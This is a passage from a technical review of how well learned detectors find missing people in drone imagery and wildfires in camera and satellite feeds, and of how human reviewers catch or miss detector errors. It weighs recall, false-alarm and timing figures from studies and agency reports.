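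The system sent about 42,000 times less data than the original video on one flight with staged events, and 156,000 times less on a flight where nothing happened. A large saving in data therefore does not show that the software kept the important parts.

Skipping parts of a frame can sometimes improve detection while reducing computation. On thermal images, Venkat and Anjali used a simple rule to pick out small spots that differed from their surroundings, then ran their own very small network on those spots alone. It found 10.4% of the people in recording blocks kept out of training, compared with 5.7% when the same network examined the whole frame. With thresholds fixed beforehand, both versions raised just under 0.2 false alarms per frame. The rule removed background that could have caused false alarms, which allowed a lower threshold, and it cut the arithmetic by four fifths. YOLO11n found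 54.5% with slightly fewer false alarms, but needed about 11 times as much arithmetic. Most rescuers would accept the extra arithmetic if the drone could carry the computer.

### Storing the network's numbers in fewer bits

A network normally stores each of its internal numbers in 32 bits. Using 16 bits halves the memory and often speeds up the calculation. Ning and Vandewalle found that switching to 16 bits changed the average precision of three detectors by at most 0.14 points. With 8 bits, each number must be rounded to one of only 256 values. A large, sharp target can usually still be detected after this rounding, but the slight difference between a grey jacket and grey rock may be lost.

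Ghitri ran two versions of YOLOv8n on a small processor made for neural networks. The fully 8-bit version took 11.4 milliseconds per image but was noticeably worse at finding small or low-contrast people, especially those lying down. Ghitri therefore kept the network's fixed weights at 8 bits and used 16 bits for the values it calculates from each image, which took 37.3 milliseconds. Both versions are far faster than a search at 100 m requires, so there is little reason to accept the 8-bit version's weaker detection. Ghitri gives no recall figure for the 8-bit version and tested only at 15 and 30 m. People would appear smaller from normal search heights, so the loss could be greater there.

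### Time and power on the drone

The table shows results from small computers. The power figures are for the whole board, and a dash means the study gives no figure.

| Computer | Detector | Time per frame | Power | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Tiny network on selected spots | 61 ms | 2.6 W, at 2 frames per second | Venkat and Anjali |
| Jetson Nano | Modified YOLOv5s | 450 ms | – | Ciccone and Ceruti |
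| Jetson Orin Nano | YOLOv8n | 21 ms | 10.9 W | Ning and Vandewalle |
| Jetson Orin Nano | RT-DETR | 59 ms | 12.9 W | Ning and Vandewalle |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Network for an event camera | 136 ms | 14.7 W | Ning and Vandewalle |

The event camera in the last row records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures, so it blurs less. Its network detected 37% of the people at a threshold of 0.25, compared with 30% for RT-DETR on the blurred images. However, Ning and Vandewalle simulated the camera's output from ordinary video, and waves sometimes hid a person in the simulated output.

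These times would allow full tiling on some boards but not on others. If each of 24 tiles took 21 milliseconds, a 4K frame would take half a second, and the detector could check each point 18 times in the 100 m example. At 450 milliseconds per tile, a frame would take almost 11 seconds, longer than the ground stays in view, so the drone would leave gaps unless it slowed down. Real systems may also be slower than bench tests. Ning and Vandewalle started timing after the images had been prepared and loaded into memory, while *Beyond Visual Line of Sight* reports 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per frame for a YOLOv11 detector on the same type of board.

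The computer draws on the flight battery too. Suppose a drone uses 150 W and can fly for 30 minutes. Adding a 15 W computer would shorten the flight by almost three minutes, and adding the Raspberry Pi would shorten it by about half a minute, even before counting their weight. Reducing computation may not save much of this power. Venkat and Anjali's rule for selecting spots cut the power above idle by about a third, but total power by only 6%, because the idle board used most of it. They did not run YOLO11n on the Raspberry Pi, so its speed and power use there are unknown.

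### Sending the best crops to the ground

A drone can also share the work with a larger computer on the ground. Venkat and Anjali designed their second network for this purpose. The drone sends down a small picture of each of YOLO11n's 16 strongest marks, and the second network gives each one a new score. This network has 842,000 parameters, fewer than YOLO11n, but it only has to process one small picture at a time.

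On held-out HERIDAL locations, the new scores raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7%, with no clear change in false alarms. The 95% interval for the gain is 2.4 to 12.5 points, and about half the gain came from one location that contained 42% of the people. The ground model did not raise recall when Venkat and Anjali's tiny detector chose the crops, so the benefit depends on which detector chooses them.

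The ground model cannot find anyone whom the drone leaves out of the 16 crops it sends. YOLO11n's full list of marks included 81% of the people, while its top 16 included 71%. Sending more crops would include some of the people left out but would use more of the radio link's capacity.

The 16 crops take up 154 KB per frame. At two frames per second, one drone would send about 2.5 megabits per second and four would send 9.9. Compressed video from one of the car park flights, at a much lower resolution than 4K, took 7.7 megabits per second. Venkat and Anjali did not compare the crops with compressed still pictures, so the saving is uncertain. Sending crops once every two seconds would take about 0.6 megabits per second per drone and still capture each point four times from 100 m.

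At two frames per second, the ground model's 0.64 false alarms per frame add up to about 77 per minute. Many would be the same rock detected in successive frames, so the software would need to group them before showing them to anyone.

### When to wait for a better result

A drone can run a quick detector during the flight and save the full-resolution images for a slower analysis after landing. The team learns right away of anything the quick detector finds, and the slower analysis may find a person it missed. This works only if the system saves the original images, not just alerts or crops.

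Sometimes a team does have to choose, for example when it has only one computer or one reviewer. Suppose the fast method finds a share r₁ of people and the slow one a share r₂, and the chance of survival halves every H hours. If nobody else finds the person, the slow method saves more lives as long as the extra delay is less than

H × log₂(r₂/r₁)

The rise from 44.9% to 53.7% justifies a delay of about a quarter of H, the time in which the chance of survival halves. That is 15 minutes if the chance halves every hour, or six hours if it halves once a day. For the walker filmed from 117 m, going from one pass to four raised the share from 2% to 89%, which would justify a delay of more than five hours even if the chance of survival halved every hour. These shares are per image, so they are only a proxy for the chance of finding someone in a real search.

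Delay matters more when the person is moving. Someone drifting at half a metre per second will be 900 m away after 30 minutes, so even a perfect detection in an image that old gives only a starting point for another search. A live detector may then be more useful, even if its recall is modest. On land, an injured hiker will probably still be in the same place, which favours slower, more accurate analysis.

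The choice is harder when better detection requires slower or lower flight. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) points out that flying lower or returning to an uncertain spot takes flight time and leaves other ground unobserved. In 25 minutes at 10 metres per second, the drone in the first example could photograph about 234 hectares from 100 m but 70 from 30 m, ignoring turns and overlap. If the missing person is equally likely to be anywhere in the 234 hectares, a low flight that detects 90% of the people it photographs has a 27% chance of finding that person, while a high flight that detects 40% has a 40% chance, so the high flight is the better first search.

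The answer changes for someone who is hard to see. In Venkat and Anjali's clips from 60 m and above, even 24 passes per frame rarely found a still person in earth-coloured clothes. If the high flight has a 5% chance of finding such a person and the low flight 50%, their chances of success over the same area are 5% and 15%. The low flight is then worth its extra time, and a thermal camera might be worthwhile too. Running a slower network on the same high-altitude pictures would probably not help much.

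## How well do learned detectors find wildfires?

Unlike a drone, a fire camera photographs the same view every few minutes and can send its pictures to large computers. The hard part is distinguishing smoke, which has no fixed shape or colour, from cloud, fog, dust and steam.

### How camera systems tell smoke from cloud

The simplest method is to examine each image by itself. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) tested two small detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on D-Fire, a public set of fire and smoke images, with thresholds meant to catch 95% of the images that showed either. Both detectors met that target overall because they caught more than 99% of the images that showed flames and smoke together, but they caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of those that showed smoke without flames. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system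 would do worse than the overall figure suggests.

Foggy woodland, mountain clouds and a bedroom lamp set off false alarms. In images from fixed hillside cameras, the detectors also marked small spots near the horizon, some of which may have been real smoke that the labellers had missed.

A second image of the same view helps distinguish smoke from its lookalikes because they move differently. A plume grows from one point on the ground and drifts downwind, while a cloud moves as a whole and dust follows the vehicle that raised it. *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025) describes SmokeyNet, a detector for cameras in Southern California that uses this difference. One network extracts visual features from each image, another compares them across two consecutive images, and a third predicts whether there is smoke. SmokeyNet did better than standard single networks but still raised many false alarms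 on clouds and haze.

Steam is hard to tell from smoke because it also rises from a fixed point. Rogers reports in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* that developers had to teach California's system to ignore the Geysers geothermal fields. The chief executive of the camera company Pano AI recalls in Connecticut Public's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that the company once mistook the spray from a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for smoke.

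Waiting for a second picture delays the alert by about two minutes with California's cameras, which take that long to turn full circle. The wait removes a false alarm only if its cause changes in that time, and a fog bank that looks like smoke will probably still look like smoke two minutes later.

A bearing from a second camera fixes the plume's position, although at 30 km a one-degree error moves the bearing line by about 520 m. The second view can also reveal a false alarm, since a wisp of fog that seems to rise from a ridge may look different from the side. According to Microsoft, which helped improve California's software, the software compares camera angles and verifies the location before it sends an alert.

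Pano AI's own analysts check the picture behind every alert before the alert reaches a customer, while dispatch centres check California's alerts. At night, Pano AI's software looks for heat instead of smoke, as Tracy (2026) explains in *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires*.

### How far the cameras can see

California's cameras can see up to 60 miles on a clear day and 120 miles on a clear night, according to a 2023 news release by CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency. A small plume will usually have to be much closer for a detector to find it. In Tasmania, cameras have detected fires at record distances of 78 km by day and 130 km at night, according to The Star's *Smoke alert! Early detection cameras can prevent deadly bushfires in Australia* (2026). In limited trials in southern Australia, the University of South Australia had good results out to 20 km.

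Hills limit detection as much as distance does, because a camera cannot see a fire at the bottom of a canyon until the smoke rises above the rim. FWPA's *Scoping an Automated Forest Fire Detection and Suppression Framework* (2025), a study for Australia's forest industry, modelled the view from existing fire towers in one plantation region. Large areas were out of view when the smoke column was 20 m high, but only small areas when it reached 50 m. A fire in a hidden valley is therefore often found only after it has grown.

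*Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) estimated that, of 817 Californian fires that started in 2024, 49.8% were within 10 km of a camera and 92.8% were within 32 km. Both figures are upper limits on recall because they count every fire within range as detected. The paper uses 2024 because fires from 2021 to 2023 had influenced where the cameras were placed. Testing on those years would have overstated the network's coverage, much as testing a detector on its training sites overstates its accuracy.

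### California's figures

California's camera network, ALERTCalifornia, sends alerts to all 21 of CAL FIRE's command centres. According to the latest totals in CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, more than 1,300 cameras have alerted the agency to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before an emergency call. The table compares these totals with earlier figures. A dash means CAL FIRE's published statements give no number.

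| Period | Fires flagged | Flagged before an emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| First two months of the 2023 pilot, six command centres | – | 77 |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) |
| 2025 | – | 915 |
| Latest total, no period given | 3,600 | More than half |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile if the total covers a single year. *Fighting damaging wildfires with smart technology*, a page by Axis, which makes the cameras, quotes CAL FIRE's intelligence chief, Phillip SeLegue, as saying that all 3,600 alerts came in 2025. If so, more than 1,800 would have come before an emergency call. But SeLegue told Connecticut Public that in 2025 the cameras detected 915 fires before the public reported them.

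The 3,600 fires are more likely a running total since 2023. The first three rows add up to 1,628 fires flagged before a call, and the rest of 2023 and the first part of 2026 could have taken the number past 1,800. The two figures may also count fires on different land. Cal OES's figure of "over 900" covers state lands, according to *Governor Newsom highlights robust investments in fire prevention*, published by the state emergency office.

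### Why beating the emergency call is not recall

Rogers reports that CAL FIRE had 7,553 wildfires in its jurisdiction in 2024. The cameras picked up 22% of them and missed the other 5,885. They picked up 8% of all the fires before anyone called. The better-known figure, 38%, is the share of alerts that arrived before an emergency call, so it leaves out the fires the cameras missed.

Even the 22% is not the detector's recall, because many of the fires were out of the cameras' view. If the distances in the 2024 sample of 817 fires also held for all 7,553, about 3,760 fires would have started within 10 km of a camera and 7,010 within 32 km. The cameras would then have detected at most 44% of the fires within 10 km and 24% of those within 32 km. These figures are rough, since the sample may not be typical and some fires were probably out before their smoke rose into view. They suggest that the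 network misses many fires within its nominal range, but they don't show how many of those misses are due to the detector.

The share of detected fires that a detector flags before anyone calls also depends on how quickly people call. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 fires in a remote forest and 80 of 100 near a city, so its recall is 80% in both places. If it beats the first caller to 60 of the forest fires and 8 of the city fires, it is first to flag 75% of the fires it finds in the forest and 10% of those it finds near the city.

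Average head starts need to be read with similar care. A meteorologist at Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electric utility, says its cameras give notice about 45 minutes before the first emergency call on average (Pineda and Peterson, 2026, *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*). The utility's forestry director cites shorter leads of 10 to 25 minutes in Scientific American's *Can AI stop wildfires before they start?*. An average like this can change a great deal if it includes the fires that callers reported first. If a camera is 60 and 30 minutes early for two fires and 10 and 20 minutes late for two others, its average lead is 45 minutes for the two fires it detected first but 15 minutes for all four.

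### Pano AI and the "90% catch rate"

Pano AI, based in San Francisco, supplies cameras and analysts to utilities, forestry companies and fire agencies. By August 2026 it had more than 1,400 cameras in 17 US states, according to Tracy. Pineda and Peterson report that it charges about $50,000 a year per camera. At that price, the 71 cameras that Arizona Public Service planned to have by the end of the summer would cost about $3.6 million a year.

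The utility's cameras picked up the Diamond Fire in Arizona's Coconino National Forest in March 2026. The software flagged possible smoke, and analysts ruled out cloud and dust before alerting the utility and the state forest service. Firefighters contained the fire before it grew past 7 acres (2.8 hectares). Each step from detection to response worked, but the cameras' effect on the outcome is hard to judge because the published account does not include when anyone else noticed the fire.

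Pano AI says it detected 725 wildfires in the United States in 2025. More than 77,000 were reported nationwide, but the company's cameras cover only part of the country. Calculating the system's recall would require a count of the fires that started within view of the cameras.

KSL's *AI cameras now watching for wildfires in southwestern Utah* comes closer to a recall figure with a "90% wildfire catch rate", but that number may instead describe how often the state forestry division's crews stop fires while they are small. It comes from the division's Karl Hunt, who claimed "over a 90% catch rate" and explained that this meant catching fires at 10 acres or less. CAL FIRE has a similar goal for its crews, to keep 95% of fires to 10 acres, and it had that goal in 2023, when its AI alerts were only months old.

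Even if the figure does describe the cameras, its meaning depends on which fires it counts. Suppose 100 fires start within view of the cameras, and the cameras flag 50 of them, 46 of those before they pass 10 acres. Those 46 are 92% of the fires the cameras flagged, but only 46% of the fires they could have seen. To calculate the second percentage, an agency needs to list fires from other sources, such as emergency calls, aircraft, satellites and burn scars, and check which ones had smoke in view of a camera.

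### How a low false alarm rate becomes thousands of alarms

Researchers usually test smoke detectors on individual images and report false alarms per image. Even a very low rate can produce more false alarms than a dispatch centre can handle. Rogers writes that each ALERTCalifornia camera takes 12 photographs per two-minute rotation, or 8,640 a day. At that pace, 1,200 cameras take about 10.4 million a day, close to the 10 million that the network's co-director gave Connecticut Public. The table shows how many false alarms several rates would produce if the software checked every image and treated each mark as a separate alarm.

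| False alarms per image | Per camera per day | Whole network per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 86 | 104,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.6 | 10,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 1,040 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 104 |

A detector that raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 empty images would send each of the 21 command centres about 500 false alarms a day, or about one every three minutes. The cameras picked up an average of 4.6 real fires a day in 2024. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 23 false alarms for each real fire.

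Real systems can raise fewer alarms than a per-image rate implies by grouping detections. If the same cloud triggers detections in 30 images in an hour, the dispatcher needs to see only one alarm. The reduction depends on how long clouds and fog last at each site, so it can't be calculated from a per-image rate. A fire agency needs a test that runs the detector on continuous footage with a fixed threshold and counts the alarms per camera per day. Published counts of this kind are rare. The same test could also measure how many fires the system finds within, say, 10 minutes of the smoke coming into view.

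In almost two months of the 2023 pilot, the system alerted CAL FIRE's staff to 128 incidents before an emergency call, and 77 proved to be fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?*. The other 51 may have been false alarms or fires that nobody found. They averaged less than one a day across six command centres, which is manageable. However, one battalion chief's text message referred to an anomaly that "has been confirmed", which suggests that someone had already screened the alerts. The number of raw alarms could have been much higher.

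Some detections are correct but still waste time. Crews in Utah told Hunt that the cameras alert them even to prescribed burns, which fire agencies light on purpose. A dispatch centre needs a list of planned burns to dismiss such alerts quickly.

### Trials against a human lookout

Researchers can measure what fire-detection cameras miss by lighting fires and comparing the cameras with a trained observer in a fire tower. Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues did this near Tumut in New South Wales, Australia, for *Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (2010), after several companies proposed camera systems to the government following the Black Saturday bushfires of February 2009. Two of the systems tested, FireWatch and Forest Watch, searched images for smoke automatically, and the companies' operators checked the results. The third, EYEfi, had no automatic smoke detection at the time.

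| Research fires | Seen by tower observer | Reported by FireWatch | Reported by Forest Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six lit in forest fuels | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Six stationary fires, two of them at night | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The cameras did better on 37 larger burns by land managers, but they failed to report a high proportion of more than 250 private fires, most of them lit by farmers to burn off fields. False alarms were not a problem. Matthews and colleagues concluded that the cameras were slower and less reliable than a trained observer and could not replace staffed towers, though they could help at night or in remote places.

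The trial was so small that its result, one fire reported out of six, is compatible with a true reporting rate anywhere from less than 1% to 64%. The weather was also mild, so the results may not apply to a hot, windy summer day. Modern learned detectors may do much better than the software of 2010. But the design has an advantage over most recent claims because the researchers lit the fires and so knew how many there were. The tower observer also showed that the smoke the cameras missed was visible to a person.

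Australian agencies have since begun new trials. Forest Fire Management Victoria's *Testing AI's potential for early bushfire detection* describes a test of commercial AI cameras that run day and night alongside the agency's 64 lookouts. The lookouts could supply an independent list of fires for calculating the cameras' recall, but only for the hours when they are on duty. The agency expects the cameras to help most when the lookouts are off duty, and to calculate recall for those hours it would need test fires or later reports from the public.

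South Australia's government is running another trial, described in PIRSA's *AI camera to boost bushfire detection at Mount Crawford*, and offers footage of unplanned fires that cameras detected elsewhere in the state between 2023 and 2026. The footage can show how early the smoke became visible, but it leaves out the fires the cameras missed. Neither agency's announcement is evidence of accuracy yet, and the 2010 trial is still unusual in publishing both the fires and the misses.

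### What satellites add

Satellites can monitor places without cameras, but there is a trade-off between how sharp their images are and how often they take them. The table compares three systems. GOES is a US weather satellite in geostationary orbit. VIIRS is an instrument on polar-orbiting satellites that supplies many of the detections on FIRMS, NASA's public fire map. FireSat is a new group of satellites built only for fires. The times between images, and the pixel sizes for VIIRS and FireSat, come from a slide published by the National Academies.

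| System | Pixel width | Time between looks | Average wait for the next look | Share of a pixel that a fire 5 m across fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOES, over North America | About 2 km | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.0006% |
| VIIRS | 375 m | 12 hours | 6 hours | 0.02% |
| FireSat, three satellites | 80 m | 12 hours | 6 hours | 0.4% |
| FireSat, full fleet | 80 m | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.4% |

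The fourth column assumes evenly spaced passes. The last column shows why GOES can scan every five minutes and still detect a fire late. A small fire barely changes the reading of such a large pixel, so it has to grow or burn hotter before it stands out from warm ground. FireSat can detect fires as small as 5 by 5 m, according to Muon Space (2026), which builds it. With three satellites, though, the average wait for a pass would be six hours, and sending the data down and processing it takes more time.

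Muon Space launched the first three operational FireSat satellites on July 7, 2026, after a year of tests with a single prototype. The satellites then needed about three months of testing before entering service, according to StateScoop's *As wildfire satellites enter orbit, early adopter states prepare for new data*. Earth Fire Alliance, the non-profit group behind FireSat, released the satellites' first fire images on September 16 and announced a campaign on October 22 to calibrate the instruments and validate their results (Earth Fire Alliance, *Newsroom*, 2026).

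The early images show that the instruments are sensitive. On one pass over New South Wales they detected several small, cool fires on farmland, and partners in Portugal confirmed that a single hotspot near Porto was the end of a small wildfire. The prototype had earlier recorded a roadside fire in Oregon that other satellites missed. But these are selected examples, like the drone makers' rescue stories, and can't be used to calculate recall or a false alarm rate. To measure recall, the validation campaign would need a separate record of the fires burning during each pass, including those the satellites missed.

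Sources differ on the schedule for the full fleet. Muon Space aims for hourly passes by 2029, while the California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force expects more than 50 satellites and a pass every 20 minutes by 2030 (*California Launches "FireSat" Wildfire-detection Satellites*, 2026). Tracy says the aim is to detect new fires within 20 minutes of ignition, but even with passes 20 minutes apart, a fire that starts just after one pass would wait almost that long for the next. Muon Space also says the satellites see through smoke and clouds. Infrared light passes through smoke and some thin cloud, but thick cloud blocks it.

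With two passes a day, FireSat will rarely detect a fire in a populated area before a camera or a caller does. The first agencies to use it also want it for other purposes. Texas's forest service told StateScoop that it wants to improve its forecasts of fire spread and record previously undocumented fires, and Oregon's fire marshal wants to add the data to the maps that incident commanders use. Greece also has four small wildfire satellites of its own, launched on May 3, 2026, according to ESA's *Hellenic Fire System satellites launched for Greece* (2026).

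### Whether earlier warnings mean smaller fires

Earlier warnings should help, because a fire's area grows faster than its width. If a fire spreads outwards in a circle at 3 metres per minute and a crew arrives 50 minutes after it starts, the fire will cover 7 hectares (17 acres). If a camera gets the crew there 20 minutes sooner, the fire will cover 2.5 hectares (6 acres), and the crew will have a much better chance of stopping it. If a strong wind drives the fire ten times as fast, the two areas are about 700 and 250 hectares. The head start then saves more land, but the crew probably cannot stop the fire either way.

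Matthews and colleagues cite studies of Australian fires which found that a crew's chance of early success depends on the delay between detection and the first attack, the weather, the vegetation and the fire's size when the crew arrives. Earlier detection helps because the fire is smaller when the crew gets there.

CAL FIRE's evidence that the detectors keep fires smaller consists mostly of single cases. At 2:33 a.m. on July 6, 2025, a camera near Auburn raised an alert when nobody had called to report a fire, and crews stopped the fire at 30 by 30 feet. After a similar fire on Mount Laguna in 2023, a battalion chief guessed that it would have burned hundreds of acres without the early alert. The guess is plausible, but some small fires at night go out or spread slowly until morning, and no one can tell whether this one would have. Scientific American describes smaller fires as a hope rather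 than a result. Muon Space's figure of more than $1 billion a year in avoided damage is a projection that assumes hourly satellite passes.

To measure the cameras' effect, researchers could compare fires that started in similar weather and vegetation, at similar distances from a fire station, with and without a camera in view. This would be a better test than comparing California's burned area before and after the cameras arrived, because weather changes that total greatly from year to year and CAL FIRE grew from about 8,500 positions in 2019 to more than 14,000 in 2026. The 2023 pilot also created a natural comparison, because six command centres received AI alerts about two months before the other fifteen. But two months may include too few large fires, which do most of the damage, to give a clear answer.

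Cameras help least where many people are awake and have phones. If residents call within three minutes, a camera that turns every two minutes, and whose pictures a person must then check, can hardly save any time. In New South Wales, the public and agency staff reported more than 95% of the fires known to the Rural Fire Service between 2004 and 2009, while its lookouts reported less than 1%. Rogers writes that residents reported the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 almost as soon as they began, and that hurricane-force winds then spread the flames too fast for early detection to help much. The camera network was still useful after the first calls, because emergency managers could use it to follow the large fires and watch for new ones.

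AI cameras are most likely to help in remote areas and at night, when a fire can burn for hours before anyone notices. Agencies and utilities already use them mostly in rural and remote areas, according to Pineda and Peterson. But "there's still a vast wildland area that's uncovered," Leland O'Driscoll, who manages cameras across Oregon and Washington, says in Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026). An agency choosing a site for its next camera could check its records for places where past fires had already grown large by the time of the first call.

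## Can people checking the output catch the errors?

Almost every detector in use passes its findings to a person before anyone acts on them. That person can correct false alarms, where the detector has marked something else, such as a rock, and silent misses, where it has failed to mark someone in the picture. A reviewer can reject false alarms by looking only at the marks, but has to search the whole picture to notice a silent miss, which is the work the detector was supposed to save.

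### How well crews search without a detector

In October 2024, 12 professional crews, six flying helicopters and six flying drones, took part in SAVIOUR, a field experiment during a rescue exercise in Rogaland, Norway. All had thermal and colour cameras except one helicopter crew, which searched by eye. *Beyond Platform Type* (Nilsen, Størdal and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 48 flights over three areas. Each area held five or six volunteers, who stayed still and wore outdoor clothing with a coloured T-shirt and hat on top. The crews didn't know how many people were there. The table gives the average share of people found per flight.

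| Area | Size | Drone crews | Helicopter crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pasture | 61 hectares | 93% | 83% |
| Mixed deciduous forest and bushes | 22 hectares | 96% | 94% |
| Dense spruce forest | 11 hectares | 73% | 71% |

Crews found everyone on 26 of the 48 flights. The differences between drones and helicopters could be due to chance, but detection clearly dropped in dense forest. The figures include people hidden by trees, so they measure the probability of detection.

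Crews will probably detect people less often on a real search. The air was between 9 and 15 °C, so people stood out in thermal images, and Norwegian forests let more heat radiation through than many others. Nilsen and colleagues also acknowledge that the crews may have tried harder than usual. After each flight, the crews estimated their probability of detection, but the paper doesn't compare those estimates with the results.

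One drone team had an extra operator who ran person-detection software on a separate computer. The experiment cannot show whether the software helped, because one team was too few to analyze separately.

In an earlier study, the drone maker DJI, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) and a research firm compared drone teams with people on foot. They ran 50 trials in Ireland and Wales in 2018, randomly assigning rescuers to teams of four with or without a drone (Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues, 2018, *Drone Efficacy Study*). Each team had 60 minutes to find a yellow and black water rescue suit, placed where a hiker might have fallen. The pilots flew by hand and had colour cameras but no thermal ones.

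Teams with drones found the suit in 23 of 30 trials (77%), and teams without drones found it in 17 of 20 (85%). Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.45). The study's executive summary leaves out these success rates and reports that drone teams found the suit 191 seconds faster on average across 19 matched pairs of trials. That average excludes failed searches. If each failure is counted as the full 60 minutes, the average search time is about 29 minutes with a drone and 27 without.

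DJI had an interest in a favourable result, and its staff helped run the study and write it up. The full results are unflattering to drones, which makes them more believable than the summary. The drone teams also reported many false positives, so people watching video raise false alarms even without a detector.

### How marks change what reviewers find

The experiment closest to a real image review used drone photographs of simulated searches in Herzegovina. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, asked 48 participants to look through four sets of about 50 pictures. Each participant saw two sets with a learned detector's marks and two without. The 203 pictures contained 31 people. On its own, the detector marked 28 of them (90%) and raised 370 false alarms, or 1.8 per picture. The paper doesn't report the detector's threshold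 or whether the detector had trained on pictures from the same places.

| Participants' results | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 66% | 72% |
| Precision | 53% | 46% |
| Average time per picture | 29 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Recall on the hardest set | 76% | 63% |
| Share who found one person the detector had missed | 44% | 19% |

Marks made participants faster and raised their recall overall. The paper's conclusion adds that marks improved precision, but its own figures show a fall.

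The participants were good at rejecting false alarms. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they dismissed more than nine tenths of the 370 wrong marks. But in two of the four sets, the detector had drawn a box around every person, and participants still found only 84% and 83% of them, so they dismissed or overlooked about one in six. When a picture contained two marked people, participants often reported only one.

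The detector's marks seem to have made silent misses harder to notice. The person in the table's last row was in the same picture as somebody the detector had marked. Gotovac and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated on the marks and paid too little attention to the rest of the picture. About 24 people saw each version, so chance could just about explain the fall from 44% to 19%. The results for the hardest set show the same pattern, but that set includes this same person, so they aren't independent evidence.

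Whether marks help therefore depends on the detector. Suppose it marks a share r of the people, the reviewer accepts a share a of the correct marks, and the reviewer finds a share u of the unmarked people anyway. The share of people found is

r × a + (1 − r) × u

If a is 0.84 and u is 0.19, as in the experiment, r must exceed about 72% for the reviewer to do better than the 66% that participants achieved without marks. A detector with a recall of 50%, similar to what Venkat and Anjali measured at new locations, would lower the reviewer's result to about 52%. These figures are rough because u comes from one person who was hard to see.

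An older study, *Unusual-Object Detection in Color Video for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Thornton, 2010), had more favourable results for marks. It overlaid the output of a colour-anomaly rule on aerial video of a simulated search. Participants found more of the relevant objects, with no significant change in false detections. They could still have missed more of the unmarked objects if the marks covered most of the relevant ones.

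Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), a study of visual search with augmented-reality headsets, discusses signs that a more immersive cue makes the bias worse. If this also applies to drone video, a bold box on the pilot's screen could be more distracting than a list of pictures to check.

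Rescuers may be less prone to automation bias than the participants in many laboratory studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. A volunteer looking for a missing neighbour has a strong motive to look carefully, but motivation doesn't remove the effects of tiredness or hours of searching without a find.

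### What false alarms do to trust

People see every false alarm they check, but they learn about a miss only if somebody later finds the person. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), a study of detectors for driverless trains, reviews evidence that false alarms often harm trust and performance more than misses do. A reviewer who has dismissed 200 rocks may give the next mark only a glance. This is alarm fatigue, and it leads to missed people because the reviewer starts to reject correct marks too.

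Nobody has measured how quickly false alarms fatigue people checking rescue images. In the Herzegovina experiment, 93% of the marks were wrong, which may have contributed to participants dismissing real people, though they could also have overlooked them for other reasons. Having analysts screen fire camera alerts may only move the fatigue from dispatchers to analysts.

One way to reduce the burden is to treat strong and weak findings differently. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a system with two confidence thresholds, in which one operator supervises several drones. A finding above the higher threshold waits until the operator deals with it. If a finding passes only the lower threshold, the drone scans the spot again and the operator gets an alert that expires after a set time. The drone drops the finding if the second scan doesn't raise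 the score enough. This saves the operator's attention, but if a real person scores low on both scans, the alert can disappear while the operator is busy.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Most of the evidence comes from radiology and baggage screening. In a simulated baggage check cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game based on airport screening spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained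 radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare.

Targets appear well below 1% of the time in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). They can be rarer still in drone images. In the earlier example of a real search, the missing person appears in four of 10,000 frames, or 0.04%. But 11% of the pictures in the Herzegovina experiment showed someone, and every SAVIOUR flight had at least five people to find. Both experiments therefore probably overstate how well people would do in a real search.

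A detector changes how rare the targets are. In the same example, about 1% of its 303 marks are correct, so a reviewer who checks only the marks sees the person 25 times as often, per item checked, as one who checks every frame. But a reviewer who checks the unmarked frames is looking for one picture in about 9,700. The rare-target effect is therefore likely to be strongest when reviewers search for people the detector missed.

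The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that one research group tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only one helped people find more rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. It interrupted the search with bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly.

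A rescue team could try something similar by adding old pictures of people to the review and telling the reviewer about any they missed. This would also measure how alert the reviewer is. It may not be the best use of spare time, though, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Double screening might therefore suit drone images too, but researchers have yet to compare the two methods in a real search.

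### Can a reviewer notice that the detector has failed?

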